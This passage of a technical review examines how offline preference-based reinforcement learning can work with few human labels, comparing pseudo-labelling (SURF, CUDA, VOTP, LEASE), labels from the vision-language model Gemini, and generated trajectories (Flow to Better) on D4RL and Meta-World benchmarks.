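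The evidence from human judgements is limited. One of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on a new dataset for the button task. With the linear formula, LiRE succeeded 91% of the time, SeqRank 74% and independent pairs 43%. So one careful person can sort these clips well enough, but someone who knows the method and the task may be unusually consistent.

### What counts as equal effort

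Papers compare methods at equal numbers of answers, but answers differ in the work they require. Five hundred independent comparisons require 1,000 clip viewings. SeqRank can reduce this to about 500 by reusing the clip a person has just seen. In LiRE, 500 answers require 500 viewings of clips already in the list, plus at least one viewing of each of the 237 new clips. The total is about 740 if people remember each new clip while placing it in the list, and 1,000 if they rewatch it for every comparison.

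Label counts also don't account for the length of the clips. Ten comparisons of 50-step segments, as in *OPRIDE*, show a person 1,000 steps of behaviour, while Choi and colleagues' 500 comparisons of 25-step segments show 25,000. Pace and colleagues define their questions over whole trajectories, so 50 of them could take longer to answer than 50 comparisons of short clips.

Many annotators can label independent pairs at once, and later methods can reuse the labels. LiRE has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, although five people could build five lists in parallel. It also can't sort a collection of independent pairs that someone else has already labelled, because most of the comparisons it needs will be missing.

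People could also judge clips one at a time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains reward models on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The paper points out that a choice between two clips carries only one bit of information and cannot express that both are bad. A three-class rating carries up to 1.58 bits and requires watching one clip instead of two, so it can provide about three times as much information per clip watched. Ratings can also be turned into comparisons without any sorting, since every "good" clip should be preferred to every "bad" one. The paper cites an earlier study in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing.

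The saving depends on raters keeping the same standard. Someone who has watched a robot fall fifty times may call its first unsteady steps "good", then change their mind after seeing it run. When Kharyal and colleagues collect feedback during training, they allow for such shifts by merging and adding classes as behaviour improves. Christiano and colleagues found that people's scores were inconsistent, but this problem may be milder here because choosing among three broad classes takes less precision than giving a number. A fair test would compare the policies learned from ratings, independent pairs and ranked lists when people spend the same amount of time on each.

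## Can unlabelled comparisons be labelled automatically?

A ranked list implies preferences for many pairs that nobody compared directly, but only among segments that people have already ranked. For the rest of the archive, an algorithm can guess which segment in a pair a person would prefer. The reward model trains on this guess, called a pseudo-label, as if it were a human answer. Pseudo-labels need no human labelling, so experiments have been able to supplement ten labelled pairs with 50,000 unlabelled ones. But wrong guesses can make the reward model less accurate, so its quality depends heavily on how a method produces pseudo-labels and which ones it keeps.

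### Training on the reward model's own predictions

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, introduced pseudo-labelling to preference-based reinforcement learning. Their system learned online, so it could draw unlabelled pairs from everything the agent had done so far. The guesses came from the reward model itself. Each training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled pairs.
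2. For each unlabelled pair, use the current reward model to compute the probability $P$ that a person would prefer the first segment. The pseudo-label is 1 if $P$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
3. Ignore the pair unless the probability of the predicted winner is above a threshold $\tau$, which was 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task.
4. Update the reward model to reduce the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\big[\max(P,\,1-P)>\tau\big]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}.$$

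Both parts are the usual cross-entropy loss. The weight $\lambda$ of the guesses was 1.

SURF also creates more labelled pairs by temporal cropping. It takes a labelled pair of 60-step segments, cuts both to the same random length between 45 and 55 steps, and keeps the label. The two cuts can start at different points, but their lengths must match because the Bradley-Terry formula compares sums of rewards. This assumes that a person would give the same answer about a slightly shorter or shifted clip, which can fail when the decisive moment is near the edge of a segment. For example, a 45-step cut can leave out the last 15 steps, and if a robot arm grasped the object during those steps, the label no longer fits what remains.

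Cropping also makes the pseudo-labels more informative. The reward model predicts each label from the full segments but trains on the cropped ones, so it learns to predict the same preference for both. Without cropping, a pseudo-label would only make the model more confident in its existing prediction.

On a Meta-World window-opening task, SURF needed 400 scripted labels to match an agent trained on the true reward. The same system without pseudo-labels and cropping needed about 2,500. On a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and combining them worked best. The gain was largest with 50 or 100 labels. Multiplying the states by a random factor helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to them made performance worse.

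### Confident guesses are mostly easy ones

The confidence threshold determines which pairs the reward model learns from. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted winner has a probability above $\tau$ only if

$$|R_1-R_2|>\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

For a threshold of 0.95, the predicted totals must differ by more than $\log 19\approx2.94$. The gap must exceed 4.60 for a threshold of 0.99 and 6.91 for 0.999. A pair in which one robot runs and the other lies on the ground will easily pass, but a pair of decent runs probably won't. A policy needs comparisons between decent runs to get from decent to good.

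Each pair that passes the threshold also has little effect. The push from a label is $P-y$, so a pseudo-label of 1 pushes the totals apart with a strength of only 0.05 at $P=0.95$ and 0.01 at $P=0.99$. A human label on a pair with $P=0.5$ has a strength of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would admit more informative pairs but also more mistakes. Park and colleagues tried four thresholds from 0.95 to 0.999, and only 0.95 clearly hurt performance.

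A more serious problem is confirmation bias, in which early errors produce labels that agree with them. Suppose the first few labels favour clips in which the hopper leans far forward, because those hoppers were moving fastest. The reward model then gives a probability of 0.95 that a clip of a hopper lunging into a fall beats one of steady hopping. The pseudo-label matches this prediction, so training widens the gap between the two clips, and the pair passes the threshold more easily next time. A correct human label on the same pair would push the other way with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for the pseudo-label, making its push 19 times as strong.

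In online learning, the annotator is likely to make that correction. The policy starts to lunge because lunging earns a high reward, the new clips show hoppers falling, and the annotator ranks them lower. In offline learning with ten labels, the annotator may never be asked to compare a clip that shows a lunge.

### Selecting for agreement and variety

Kang, Jeong and Yun (2026), in *CUDA*, criticise earlier augmentation methods for choosing mostly pairs with extreme differences, which represent human preferences incompletely. Their method, first presented at a 2025 workshop, checks separately whether a guessed label is reliable and whether the pair adds variety. It uses an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, to estimate how uncertain each guess is, and discards the uncertain ones. It then sorts pairs into buckets and takes some from each.

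A filter based on disagreement can treat a pair differently than a confidence threshold would. Suppose three networks give the first segment of a pair probabilities of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. SURF's threshold would exclude the pair, but a disagreement filter can keep it because all three networks predict that the first segment is slightly better. For another pair, the probabilities are 0.999, 0.999 and 0.40. A threshold applied to either of the first two networks alone would accept this pair, but the disagreement across the ensemble shows that the guess is unreliable.

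The buckets matter because easy pairs are common. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reliable pairs compare running with falling, and the other 100 compare two good runs. A random sample of 200 will contain about 20 comparisons of good runs. If each kind has its own bucket, taking 100 pairs from each will include all 100.

Kang and colleagues report that CUDA improved on several offline methods and on earlier augmentation methods in tests with Meta-World and Control Suite recordings. Its two steps address the excess of easy pairs more directly than they address confirmation bias. Networks trained on the same ten labels can all learn to reward leaning, and so agree on the wrong answer. Close pairs are also riskier to label, since a well-calibrated prediction of 0.70 is wrong 30% of the time.

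*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this risk more cautiously. It keeps a pseudo-label only if the prediction has high confidence and low variance, which would exclude the pair at 0.70. It applies this filter to segments generated by a learned model of the environment.

### Copying labels from similar videos

The guesses can also come from sources other than the reward model. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces VOTP, which copies preferences from labelled clips to unlabelled clips that look similar. It renders each segment as a video and passes it through S3D, a network trained on many videos of everyday human activities. S3D turns the clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar clips should have embeddings close together.

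VOTP then matches labelled to unlabelled clips by optimal transport, the mathematical problem of moving piles of material into holes so that the material travels the least total distance. The labelled clips are the piles, the unlabelled clips are the holes, and the distance between a pile and a hole is the distance between the two clips' embeddings. All piles are the same size, and so are all holes.

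Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and nobody has compared clips C and D. The distances are:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 1 | 3 |
| B (rejected) | 4 | 2 |

A and B each hold half of the material, and C and D must each receive half. Moving A's share to C and B's to D has a transport cost of $0.5\times1+0.5\times2=1.5$. The opposite assignment has a total of $0.5\times3+0.5\times4=3.5$. The first plan has the lower total and matches C with the winner, A, and D with the loser, B, so VOTP predicts that a person would prefer C.

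In practice, VOTP uses a faster algorithm that spreads some material over the costlier routes as well. Write $\mu_{AC}$ for the amount that moves from A to C. If A sends 0.4 to C and 0.1 to D, and B does the reverse, the score for C over D is

$$S=\frac{\mu_{AC}\,\mu_{BD}-\mu_{AD}\,\mu_{BC}}{0.25}=\frac{0.4\times0.4-0.1\times0.1}{0.25}=0.6.$$

Dividing by 0.25 makes the highest possible score 1. If both unlabelled clips match A and B equally well, all four amounts are 0.25 and the score is 0.

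VOTP handles one unlabelled pair at a time, so with ten labelled pairs it matches 20 labelled clips to two unlabelled ones, C and D. If we ignore the spreading, the transport plan divides the 20 clips into ten that fit C better and ten that fit D better. Each labelled pair works like a vote, which goes to C if the pair's winner was matched to C and its loser to D, to D if it was the other way round, and to neither if both were matched to the same clip. The score is the difference in votes divided by ten. VOTP keeps the unlabelled pair only if the score's absolute value reaches a threshold, which was 0.15 or 0.2 for locomotion and between 0.35 and 0.45 for Meta-World. At a threshold of 0.4, one clip needs a lead of at least four votes.

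These guesses can't reinforce themselves as SURF's can, because the embeddings and the transport plan stay fixed while the reward model trains. But the plan has to send material to C and D even if neither resembles any labelled clip, and it depends only on which of them fits each labelled clip *better*. A behaviour that no annotator has seen can therefore get a label based on an incidental resemblance.

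### Results with ten labels

The main tests gave each method ten labelled pairs. VOTP could also use 10,000 unlabelled pairs for each locomotion dataset and 50,000 for each Meta-World task. Scripted teachers supplied the labels, except on hopper-medium-replay, where people did. All the policies in the table were trained with IQL, and each score is the mean of five runs. The zero and random rewards are controls from the same paper. The averages are calculated from the rows above them because the paper's own averages for SURF (59.5 and 51.0) and for LiRE on locomotion (83.2) don't quite match those rows.

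| Dataset | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Plain pairwise baseline | SURF | LiRE | VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 87.5 | 28.0 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 91.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 104.5 | 53.6 | 67.8 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 72.6 | 19.4 | 47.3 | 32.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.9 | 100.7 | 69.7 | 103.4 | 103.2 | 109.7 | 108.1 |
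| **Locomotion average** | 93.6 | 50.4 | 58.3 | 65.3 | 60.7 | 84.9 | 92.8 |
| Open a door | 79.2 | 59.6 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Open a drawer | 83.2 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Slide a plate | 56.0 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 38.0 | 57.6 |
| Sweep into a hole | 65.6 | 46.6 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| **Meta-World average** | 71.0 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 31.0 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 67.6 |

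VOTP more than doubled the baseline's average on Meta-World, but the baseline scored 20 points lower than the zero-reward control and slightly lower than the reversed true reward, which averaged 34.2. Over half of VOTP's 37-point lead therefore comes from making up for the harm done by a reward model with too few labels. VOTP still beats zero rewards by 16 points, which is most of the 20 points that the true reward adds.

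The damage is plausible because IQL's exponential weights magnify errors in a learned reward. At $\beta=10$, the setting in these tests, an action whose advantage is overestimated by 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight it should. With zero rewards, IQL imitates the recordings, and about half of them are successful in this Meta-World collection. SURF raised the Meta-World average by 18 points over the baseline, but only to about the level reached with zero rewards.

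Yang and colleagues mostly avoid D4RL in their tests because of the survival instinct. Here, the results with zero and random rewards show that three of the four locomotion datasets require a useful reward. The exception is walker2d-medium-expert, where a policy trained with a reward of zero scored 100.7.

VOTP's advantage over ranked lists is less consistent. LiRE did at least as well on five of the eight datasets, and most of VOTP's lead comes from hopper-medium-replay and the plate task. The two methods could be combined, since VOTP can start from any set of labelled pairs.

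To measure the effect of the wrong guesses, the paper also reports results for reward models trained with correct, scripted labels for the extra pairs. These averaged 92.4 on locomotion and 73.1 on Meta-World (the paper prints 80.1). Using VOTP's guesses instead worked as well on locomotion but lowered the Meta-World average by about five points.

### When a learned reward is worse than none

On hopper-medium-replay, IQL scores 87.5 with the true reward, while the baseline scores 36.5. In Shin and colleagues' results, by contrast, AWR did slightly better on this dataset with a constant reward than with the true one, but both policies were poor. D4RL's reference returns for the hopper are about −20 for a random policy and 3,234 for an expert, so AWR's return of 1127.4 with a constant reward is equivalent to a score of about 35. AWR could not make much use of any reward on this dataset, whereas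 IQL can.

With IQL, the baseline scored between the two controls, zero rewards and random rewards, which contain no information about the task. The baseline's runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4. SURF did much worse than either control, and reversed true rewards scored only 0.6.

Episodes end early when the agent falls, which may explain much of this pattern. The random rewards are positive and favour staying upright, while reversed true rewards are mostly negative and favour falling quickly. A learned reward can be mostly positive or mostly negative, since the labels don't determine the constant added to it. This would also help to explain why the per-step network did much better here when Gao and colleagues replaced negative rewards with zero.

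The VOTP paper attributes SURF's low hopper scores to confirmation bias. A badly placed constant could also cause them, alone or together with confirmation bias. Rerunning SURF without negative rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

This dataset uses human labels, and the paper reports that scripted labels did not work for any of the baselines on it, even in large numbers. One possible reason is that the hopper's bonus of 1 per step for staying upright cancels out when a script compares segments of equal length. The script then mostly picks the faster hopper, even if it is about to fall, while a person may prefer the one that looks stable. However, the comparison run with scripted labels for the extra pairs scored 91.3 on this dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the reported problem unless that run used human labels here too.

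### What the video method depends on

VOTP's labels were mostly correct. Excluding ties, they matched the scripted labels between 90% and 99% of the time on the three locomotion datasets tested and between 93% and 97% on three of the Meta-World tasks, but only 67% on the task of sweeping into a hole. The policy for that task still succeeded 57.6% of the time, close to the 59.0% achieved with scripted labels for the extra pairs. On the door task, the learned rewards also followed the true rewards more closely than the baseline's did.

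Networks trained on videos generally did better than R3M and CLIP, which process single images, and the difference was clearest on the walker and the door task. A single frame may show where the door is but not whether it is moving. Among the video networks, S3D was robust across tasks and has 31 million parameters, compared with 208 million and 478 million for the two alternatives.

Optimal transport also did better than simpler ways of using the same embeddings. One alternative copied the label of the most similar labelled pair. Another averaged the embeddings of all preferred clips and of all rejected clips, then checked which average each new clip was closer to. This did worse than copying from the most similar pair, probably because averaging blurs the differences between clips. A third took a similarity-weighted average of all the labels, which was better on some tasks but less stable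 than transport. The choice of distance measure hardly mattered. The average score over six datasets was 71.3 with Euclidean distance and 70.7 with cosine distance.

Raising the score threshold usually improved the policy because it removed doubtful guesses. On hopper-medium-replay, the highest threshold lowered performance slightly because too few pairs were left. Rendering more videos would ease this trade-off, but rendering takes a lot of computation. Once the videos exist, processing 50,000 segments with S3D takes about 20 minutes. Labelling 10,000 pairs takes about nine seconds with ten human labels. With 500 human labels, it takes an hour, or under seven minutes if 100 pairs are processed at once.

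The benefit shrinks as people provide more labels. The plain baseline needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on locomotion and about 1,000 on Meta-World. VOTP needed fewer on every dataset tested except walker2d-medium-replay.

Another experiment changed the appearance of the unlabelled clips but not the labelled ones. The table shows the average success rate for opening a door and a drawer.

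| Change to the unlabelled clips | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.6 |
| Position and direction of the light | 81.6 |
| Colour and strength of the light | 78.4 |
| Textures of the table and floor | 74.4 |
| Moving background, easy videos | 73.6 |
| Moving background, hard videos | 74.6 |

The differences are small, so the embeddings seem to reflect what the robot does more than the scenery. This tests only the labelling, because the reward model and the policy received the simulator's exact states rather than the altered images.

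When human labels replaced scripted ones, the average score over seven datasets fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. The walker datasets had the largest drops. On walker2d-medium-expert, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, below the 100.7 obtained with zero rewards. For Meta-World, four people from outside robotics provided the labels.

The last test used a real robot arm that had to lift a banana and open a drawer. The researchers recorded 40 or 50 attempts per task by controlling the arm from a keyboard, and about half succeeded. A person then labelled five pairs for the banana and ten for the drawer. In ten trials per task, VOTP lifted the banana eight times and opened the drawer seven times. The baseline succeeded five times on each task, and imitation lifted the banana twice and opened the drawer four times. Leads of two or three trials could easily be due to chance. The rewards learned for one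 failed banana attempt are more informative. The baseline gave high rewards to much of that attempt, while VOTP's rewards clearly separated it from a successful one.

### Asking a vision-language model

VOTP still needs someone to label the first few pairs. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can label pairs from a description of the task alone. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini this way on the same four Meta-World tasks in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*.

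For each pair, Gemini received the first, middle and last frames of both segments and a short goal such as "to open the drawer". It first described and compared the two sequences, then turned that answer into a preference label in response to a second request. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about ten hours. Three frames per segment were a compromise, since one showed too little of the behaviour and 30 took much longer to process.

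The table compares the accuracy of these labels with that of VOTP's guesses from ten scripted labels, leaving out ties.

| Task | Gemini: correct (%) | Gemini: judged equal (%) | VOTP: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70.0 | 3.0 | 97.4 |
| Open a door | 70.0 | 10.3 | 93.1 |
| Slide a plate | 80.7 | 35.5 | 95.2 |
| Sweep into a hole | 69.4 | 11.4 | 67.0 |

VOTP's task was easier because it could drop any pair with a low score, while Gemini had to judge random pairs. Luu and colleagues cite the Gemini 1.5 models, and newer ones may be more accurate.

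Labels that are 70% correct can be useful in large numbers. If the errors are independent, the majority label across nine similar pairs will be right about 90% of the time. But if the three frames regularly miss the moment when the gripper loses its hold, Gemini may make the same error on all nine, and more labels will not help.

The policy results suggest that the kind of labelling error matters. Luu and colleagues trained policies on the labels by contrastive preference learning, without a reward model. Gemini's accuracy was almost the same on three of the tasks, but compared with correct labels, its labels lowered success by 2 percentage points for the drawer, 14 for the door and 19 for sweeping. Across all four tasks, policies trained on Gemini's labels had an average success rate of 70.0%, compared with 78.3% for correct labels and 51.9% for imitating the recordings. Training a reward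 model on the same Gemini labels and then using IQL gave 61.7%.

These averages are somewhat optimistic because they use the best stretch of training instead of the final policy. They can't be compared directly with VOTP's 67.6%, which comes from the end of training.

Two adjustments helped with the errors. Leaving out the pairs that Gemini judged equal raised success on every task, by between 1 and 5 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training to stop it memorising individual labels, also helped at the right strength, which was 25% of the units on two tasks and 40% on the other two. Luu and colleagues found these settings by testing policies in the simulator, which a purely offline learner could not do.

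## Does it help to generate new trajectories to compare?

Pseudo-labels only add judgements about recorded segments. LEASE and Flow to Better generate new behaviour with a model trained on the recordings. LEASE generates segments to train the reward model, and Flow to Better generates whole trajectories to train the policy.

Generated behaviour brings two kinds of error. A dynamics error makes a segment physically impossible, and a labelling error marks the wrong segment as better. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (*RENEW*, 2026) give an example of a dynamics error in a maze. One generated route reaches the goal in seven steps, and another gets there in three by passing through a wall. An annotator asked which is better at the task may reasonably prefer the shortcut, even though no agent could follow it.

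The harm depends on whether the segment trains a reward model or a policy. A reward model can correctly learn from the shortcut that reaching the goal is good, but a policy that imitates the shortcut will walk into the wall.

### Generated segments for the reward model

Liu and colleagues designed LEASE for cases with about 100 labelled pairs. It works as follows:

1. Train seven transition models on the recordings and keep the best five. Each predicts the next state from the current state and action.
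2. Train three reward networks on the labelled pairs.
3. During policy training, regularly run the current policy inside the transition models to generate new segments.
4. Pseudo-label pairs of these segments with the reward networks, discard doubtful pairs, and retrain the networks on the rest together with the original labels.

The policy trains only on recorded transitions, using Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) or IQL, so any benefit from the generated segments must come through the reward model.

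Write $\bar P$ for the average probability that the three networks give the predicted winner, and $s$ for the standard deviation of their predictions. LEASE keeps a pair only if

$$\bar P>\kappa_p \quad\text{and}\quad s<\kappa_\tau.$$

The confidence threshold $\kappa_p$ was 0.85 for locomotion and 0.95 for a simulated hand. The uncertainty threshold $\kappa_\tau$ was 0.05 with CQL and 0.08 with IQL. In locomotion, a pair with predictions of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 passes. A pair with predictions of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 has a high enough average, 0.88, but fails because its standard deviation, about 0.13, is above both uncertainty thresholds.

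Both conditions guard against labelling errors but don't detect errors in the transition models. If the transition models let the hopper's foot sink through the floor and all three reward networks score the result higher, the pair passes. Disagreement between the transition models could reveal some of these cases. Sim-OPRL penalises this disagreement, but LEASE's selection rule doesn't use it. Liu and colleagues leave errors in the transition models to future work.

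They also prove an upper limit on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs. The limit is the sum of four terms: the loss on the training pairs, the share of wrong pseudo-labels times the largest possible loss on a pair, a measure of how easily the network can fit noise, and a sampling error that shrinks with more pairs. At 95% confidence, the sampling error falls from 0.41 with 100 pairs to 0.04 with 10,000. But if 13% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the largest loss is 3, the wrong labels add 0.39, which cancels that gain. The limit has no term for dynamics errors because the proof assumes that generated and labelled pairs come from the same distribution.

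The selection rule made the pseudo-labels only slightly more accurate. On three datasets for the simulated hand, average accuracy was 85.4% with no filter, 86.0% with the confidence test alone, 85.1% with the uncertainty test alone and 87.4% with both. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on existing preference datasets, so it could be lower on generated segments.

### Can 100 labels replace 2,000?

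The main test compares LEASE, using 100 labels, with a published baseline trained on 2,000 labels. It also compares LEASE with the same reward learner using 100 labels and no generated pairs. Crowd workers supplied the labels for the locomotion tasks, and a scripted teacher supplied the labels for the hand tasks. The averages below are calculated from the individual rows because two of the paper's averages do not quite match them.

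| Dataset | CQL, 2,000 labels | CQL, 100 labels | CQL, LEASE | IQL, 2,000 labels | IQL, 100 labels | IQL, LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 92.8 | 77.7 | 98.6 | 109.4 | 105.2 | 108.1 |
| hopper-medium | 54.7 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 50.8 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 57.4 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 94.3 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
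| halfcheetah-medium | 43.4 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 62.7 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 91.0 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| **Locomotion average** | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| pen-human | 9.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 50.2 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| pen-expert | 138.3 | 128.1 | 130.6 | 132.9 | 104.1 | 113.8 |
| door-human | 4.7 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| door-expert | 103.9 | 103.0 | 103.2 | 105.4 | 104.5 | 105.2 |
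| hammer-human | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| hammer-expert | 120.2 | 124.1 | 126.3 | 127.4 | 125.2 | 126.3 |
| **Hand average** | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 71.3 |

With CQL on locomotion, LEASE matches the 2,000-label baseline and scores five points higher than training on 100 labels alone. Most of that gain comes from walker2d-medium-expert, where LEASE's standard deviation was 18.1. Liu and colleagues also ran the published baseline's own code with 100 labels. It averaged 62.8 on locomotion, which reduces LEASE's lead to 1.6 points. Without walker2d-medium-expert, the published code averages 58.0 and LEASE averages 57.6.

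With IQL, LEASE is far behind on the two datasets where 2,000 labels brought the largest gains, hopper-medium-expert and halfcheetah-medium-expert. Generated pairs barely change its scores there. Liu and colleagues attribute this to narrow recordings, which lead to equally narrow generated segments. Differences in code may explain part of the gap, as the two implementations' scores differ by over 10 points on halfcheetah-medium-expert when both use CQL and the same 100 labels.

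On several other datasets, the number of labels hardly affects the score. With 100, 500 or 1,000 labels, the published code scored between 55.6 and 56.6 on hopper-medium and between 43.3 and 43.4 on halfcheetah-medium. LEASE averaged 63.6 on locomotion using CQL and only 20 labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward accuracy has little effect on some of these tasks, but they do not test a constant reward as a control.

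The clearest evidence for the selection rule is that scores were lower without it. With IQL and unfiltered pairs, scores were 53.5 on hopper-medium, 53.9 on hopper-medium-expert and 54.5 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, all lower than with no generated pairs. Filtering brought scores back to about the level reached with no generated pairs, so on these datasets it mainly kept the generated pairs from lowering scores.

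Liu and colleagues also replaced CQL with COMBO, an offline algorithm that uses a transition model to train the policy. The average score on the locomotion tasks fell from 64.4 to 62.9. The score rose from 53.2 to 73.8 on halfcheetah-medium-expert but fell from 98.6 to 79.1 on walker2d-medium-expert. Liu and colleagues suggest that such algorithms are more sensitive to errors in the learned reward.

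### Turning worse trajectories into better ones

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Better*, use generated behaviour as training data for the policy. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a score model on the labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and use it to score every unlabelled trajectory.
2. Group the trajectories into blocks of similar score, 20 for locomotion.
3. Train a diffusion model on pairs from neighbouring blocks to generate a better trajectory from a worse one.
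4. Run the best recorded trajectories, 300 for locomotion and 100 for Meta-World, through the diffusion model several times.
5. Train a policy to imitate the highest-scoring results.

The blocks turn a few labels into a large training set. If each of the 20 blocks held 50 trajectories, neighbouring blocks would provide $19\times50\times50=47{,}500$ pairs. The blocks also keep the size of the improvement fairly constant from pair to pair.

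Like the diffusion model of Pang and colleagues, this one learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ added to its training data. It receives a noisy version $\tau^1_t$ of the better trajectory, the noise level $t$ and the worse trajectory $\tau^0$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(\tau^1_t,\tau^0,t)\big\rVert^2.$$

To generate a trajectory, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 1,000 steps, guided by the trajectory it should improve.

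The method accepts a new trajectory only if its score exceeds the old one's by 5% for locomotion or 10% for Meta-World. This filter removes failed attempts at improvement, but it relies on the same score model that ordered the training pairs, so it can't remove trajectories that the model overrates. The percentage test also works only for positive scores, since a fall from −10 to −11 would count as a 10% rise.

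In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the score model is a per-step reward network whose outputs they add up over each trajectory, although they present it as an alternative to a reward model. Flow to Better needs only the totals, whereas IQL needs a reward for each step. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the correlation with the true values was 0.68 for single steps and 0.98 for whole trajectories, probably because errors on single steps partly cancel in the total. For pressing a button, however, the correlation was 0.60 for steps and 0.56 for trajectories.

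### More good data for the policy

The main tests used 15 scripted labels for each locomotion dataset and 30 for each Meta-World task. Each label compares two whole trajectories, so 15 labels can cover 30,000 locomotion steps. In the table, "Best 10%" imitates the 10% of the data with the highest true returns, and the Meta-World scores are success rates (%).

| Dataset | Best 10% | IQL, true reward | IQL, learned reward | OPRL | Flow to Better |
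|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 23.6 | 48.3 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 38.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 90.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 70.4 | 97.4 | 20.8 | 86.2 | 89.6 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.2 | 107.4 | 88.5 | 95.7 | 111.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 54.4 | 82.2 | 75.7 | 64.0 | 79.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.7 | 111.7 | 110.0 | 109.6 | 109.3 |
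| **Locomotion average** | 76.4 | 90.3 | 69.4 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| Assemble | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Press a button | 70 | 70 | 23 | 57 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 77 | 100 | 26 | 63 | 100 |
| Slide a plate | 43 | 62 | 0 | 44 | 51 |
| Sweep into a hole | 7 | 57 | 0 | 21 | 97 |
| **Meta-World average** | 40 | 61 | 10 | 37 | 70 |

Zhang and colleagues do not test imitation of the recorded trajectories with the highest *learned* scores, which would isolate the effect of generation. Their closest control, "Best 10%", has the advantage of selecting trajectories by true return. On the three medium-expert datasets, Flow to Better averages 101.9 and this control 103.3, so generation shows no benefit there. On the medium-replay datasets, Flow to Better averages 69.0 and the control 49.5. Generation seems to help when the dataset contains too few good trajectories to imitate.

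The generated trajectories fit this explanation. On hopper-medium-replay, the average true return was 1,441 for the selected recordings and 3,079 for the improved ones, but the best return rose only from 3,189 to 3,295. The diffusion model therefore mostly produces more trajectories with returns close to the best recorded one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment without preferences. They grouped trajectories by their true returns, generated better ones, and added them to the data for standard offline algorithms. The average score rose from 82.8 to 87.5 for TD3+BC, mostly because of hopper-medium-replay, but only from 89.7 to 90.2 for IQL. Extra trajectories for training the policy can therefore help without any change to the reward, though the benefit depends on the algorithm.

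Flow to Better generates each trajectory all at once, so that errors don't build up as they do when a model predicts each state from the last, but it has no filter for dynamics errors. Zhang and colleagues checked the trajectories by running each generated state and action for one step in the simulator and comparing the resulting state with the generated one. The errors stayed low throughout the 1,000 steps. The policy's score of 89.6 on hopper-medium-replay, a return of about 2,900, is also close to the average return of the generated trajectories, so they can't be wildly unrealistic. However, someone without a simulator could not run either check before using the policy.

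In ablations on hopper-medium-replay, Flow to Better scored 74.4 with 10 blocks, 89.6 with 20 and 92.8 with 30. It still scored 86.9 with a shallower diffusion model and 88.7 with a narrower one. On three narrower hopper datasets from another benchmark, it averaged 44.9, compared with 30.2 for IQL with a learned reward and 53.8 for TD3+BC with the true reward.

With Kim and colleagues' human labels, Flow to Better averaged 77.4 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 71.7 for OPRL and 63.7 for IQL with a learned reward. But on halfcheetah-medium it scored 35.1, below the 42.5 for imitating the best 10% of trajectories.

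Training Flow to Better takes about 36 hours for locomotion and 15 for Meta-World on one graphics card, compared with three hours for OPRL or Preference Transformer. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* tuned other baselines but reran Flow to Better with its default settings because a run takes about two days. The comparison may therefore understate how well Flow to Better can perform.

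*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) generates only actions, not states. At each decision, an existing policy proposes a sequence of actions and a second model transforms it into a better one. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this second model learns to move from rejected samples towards preferred ones. Since the sequence starts from the agent's actual state and contains no generated states, it cannot describe an impossible one. But each training label compares two action sequences from the same starting state, and a fixed dataset rarely contains such pairs.

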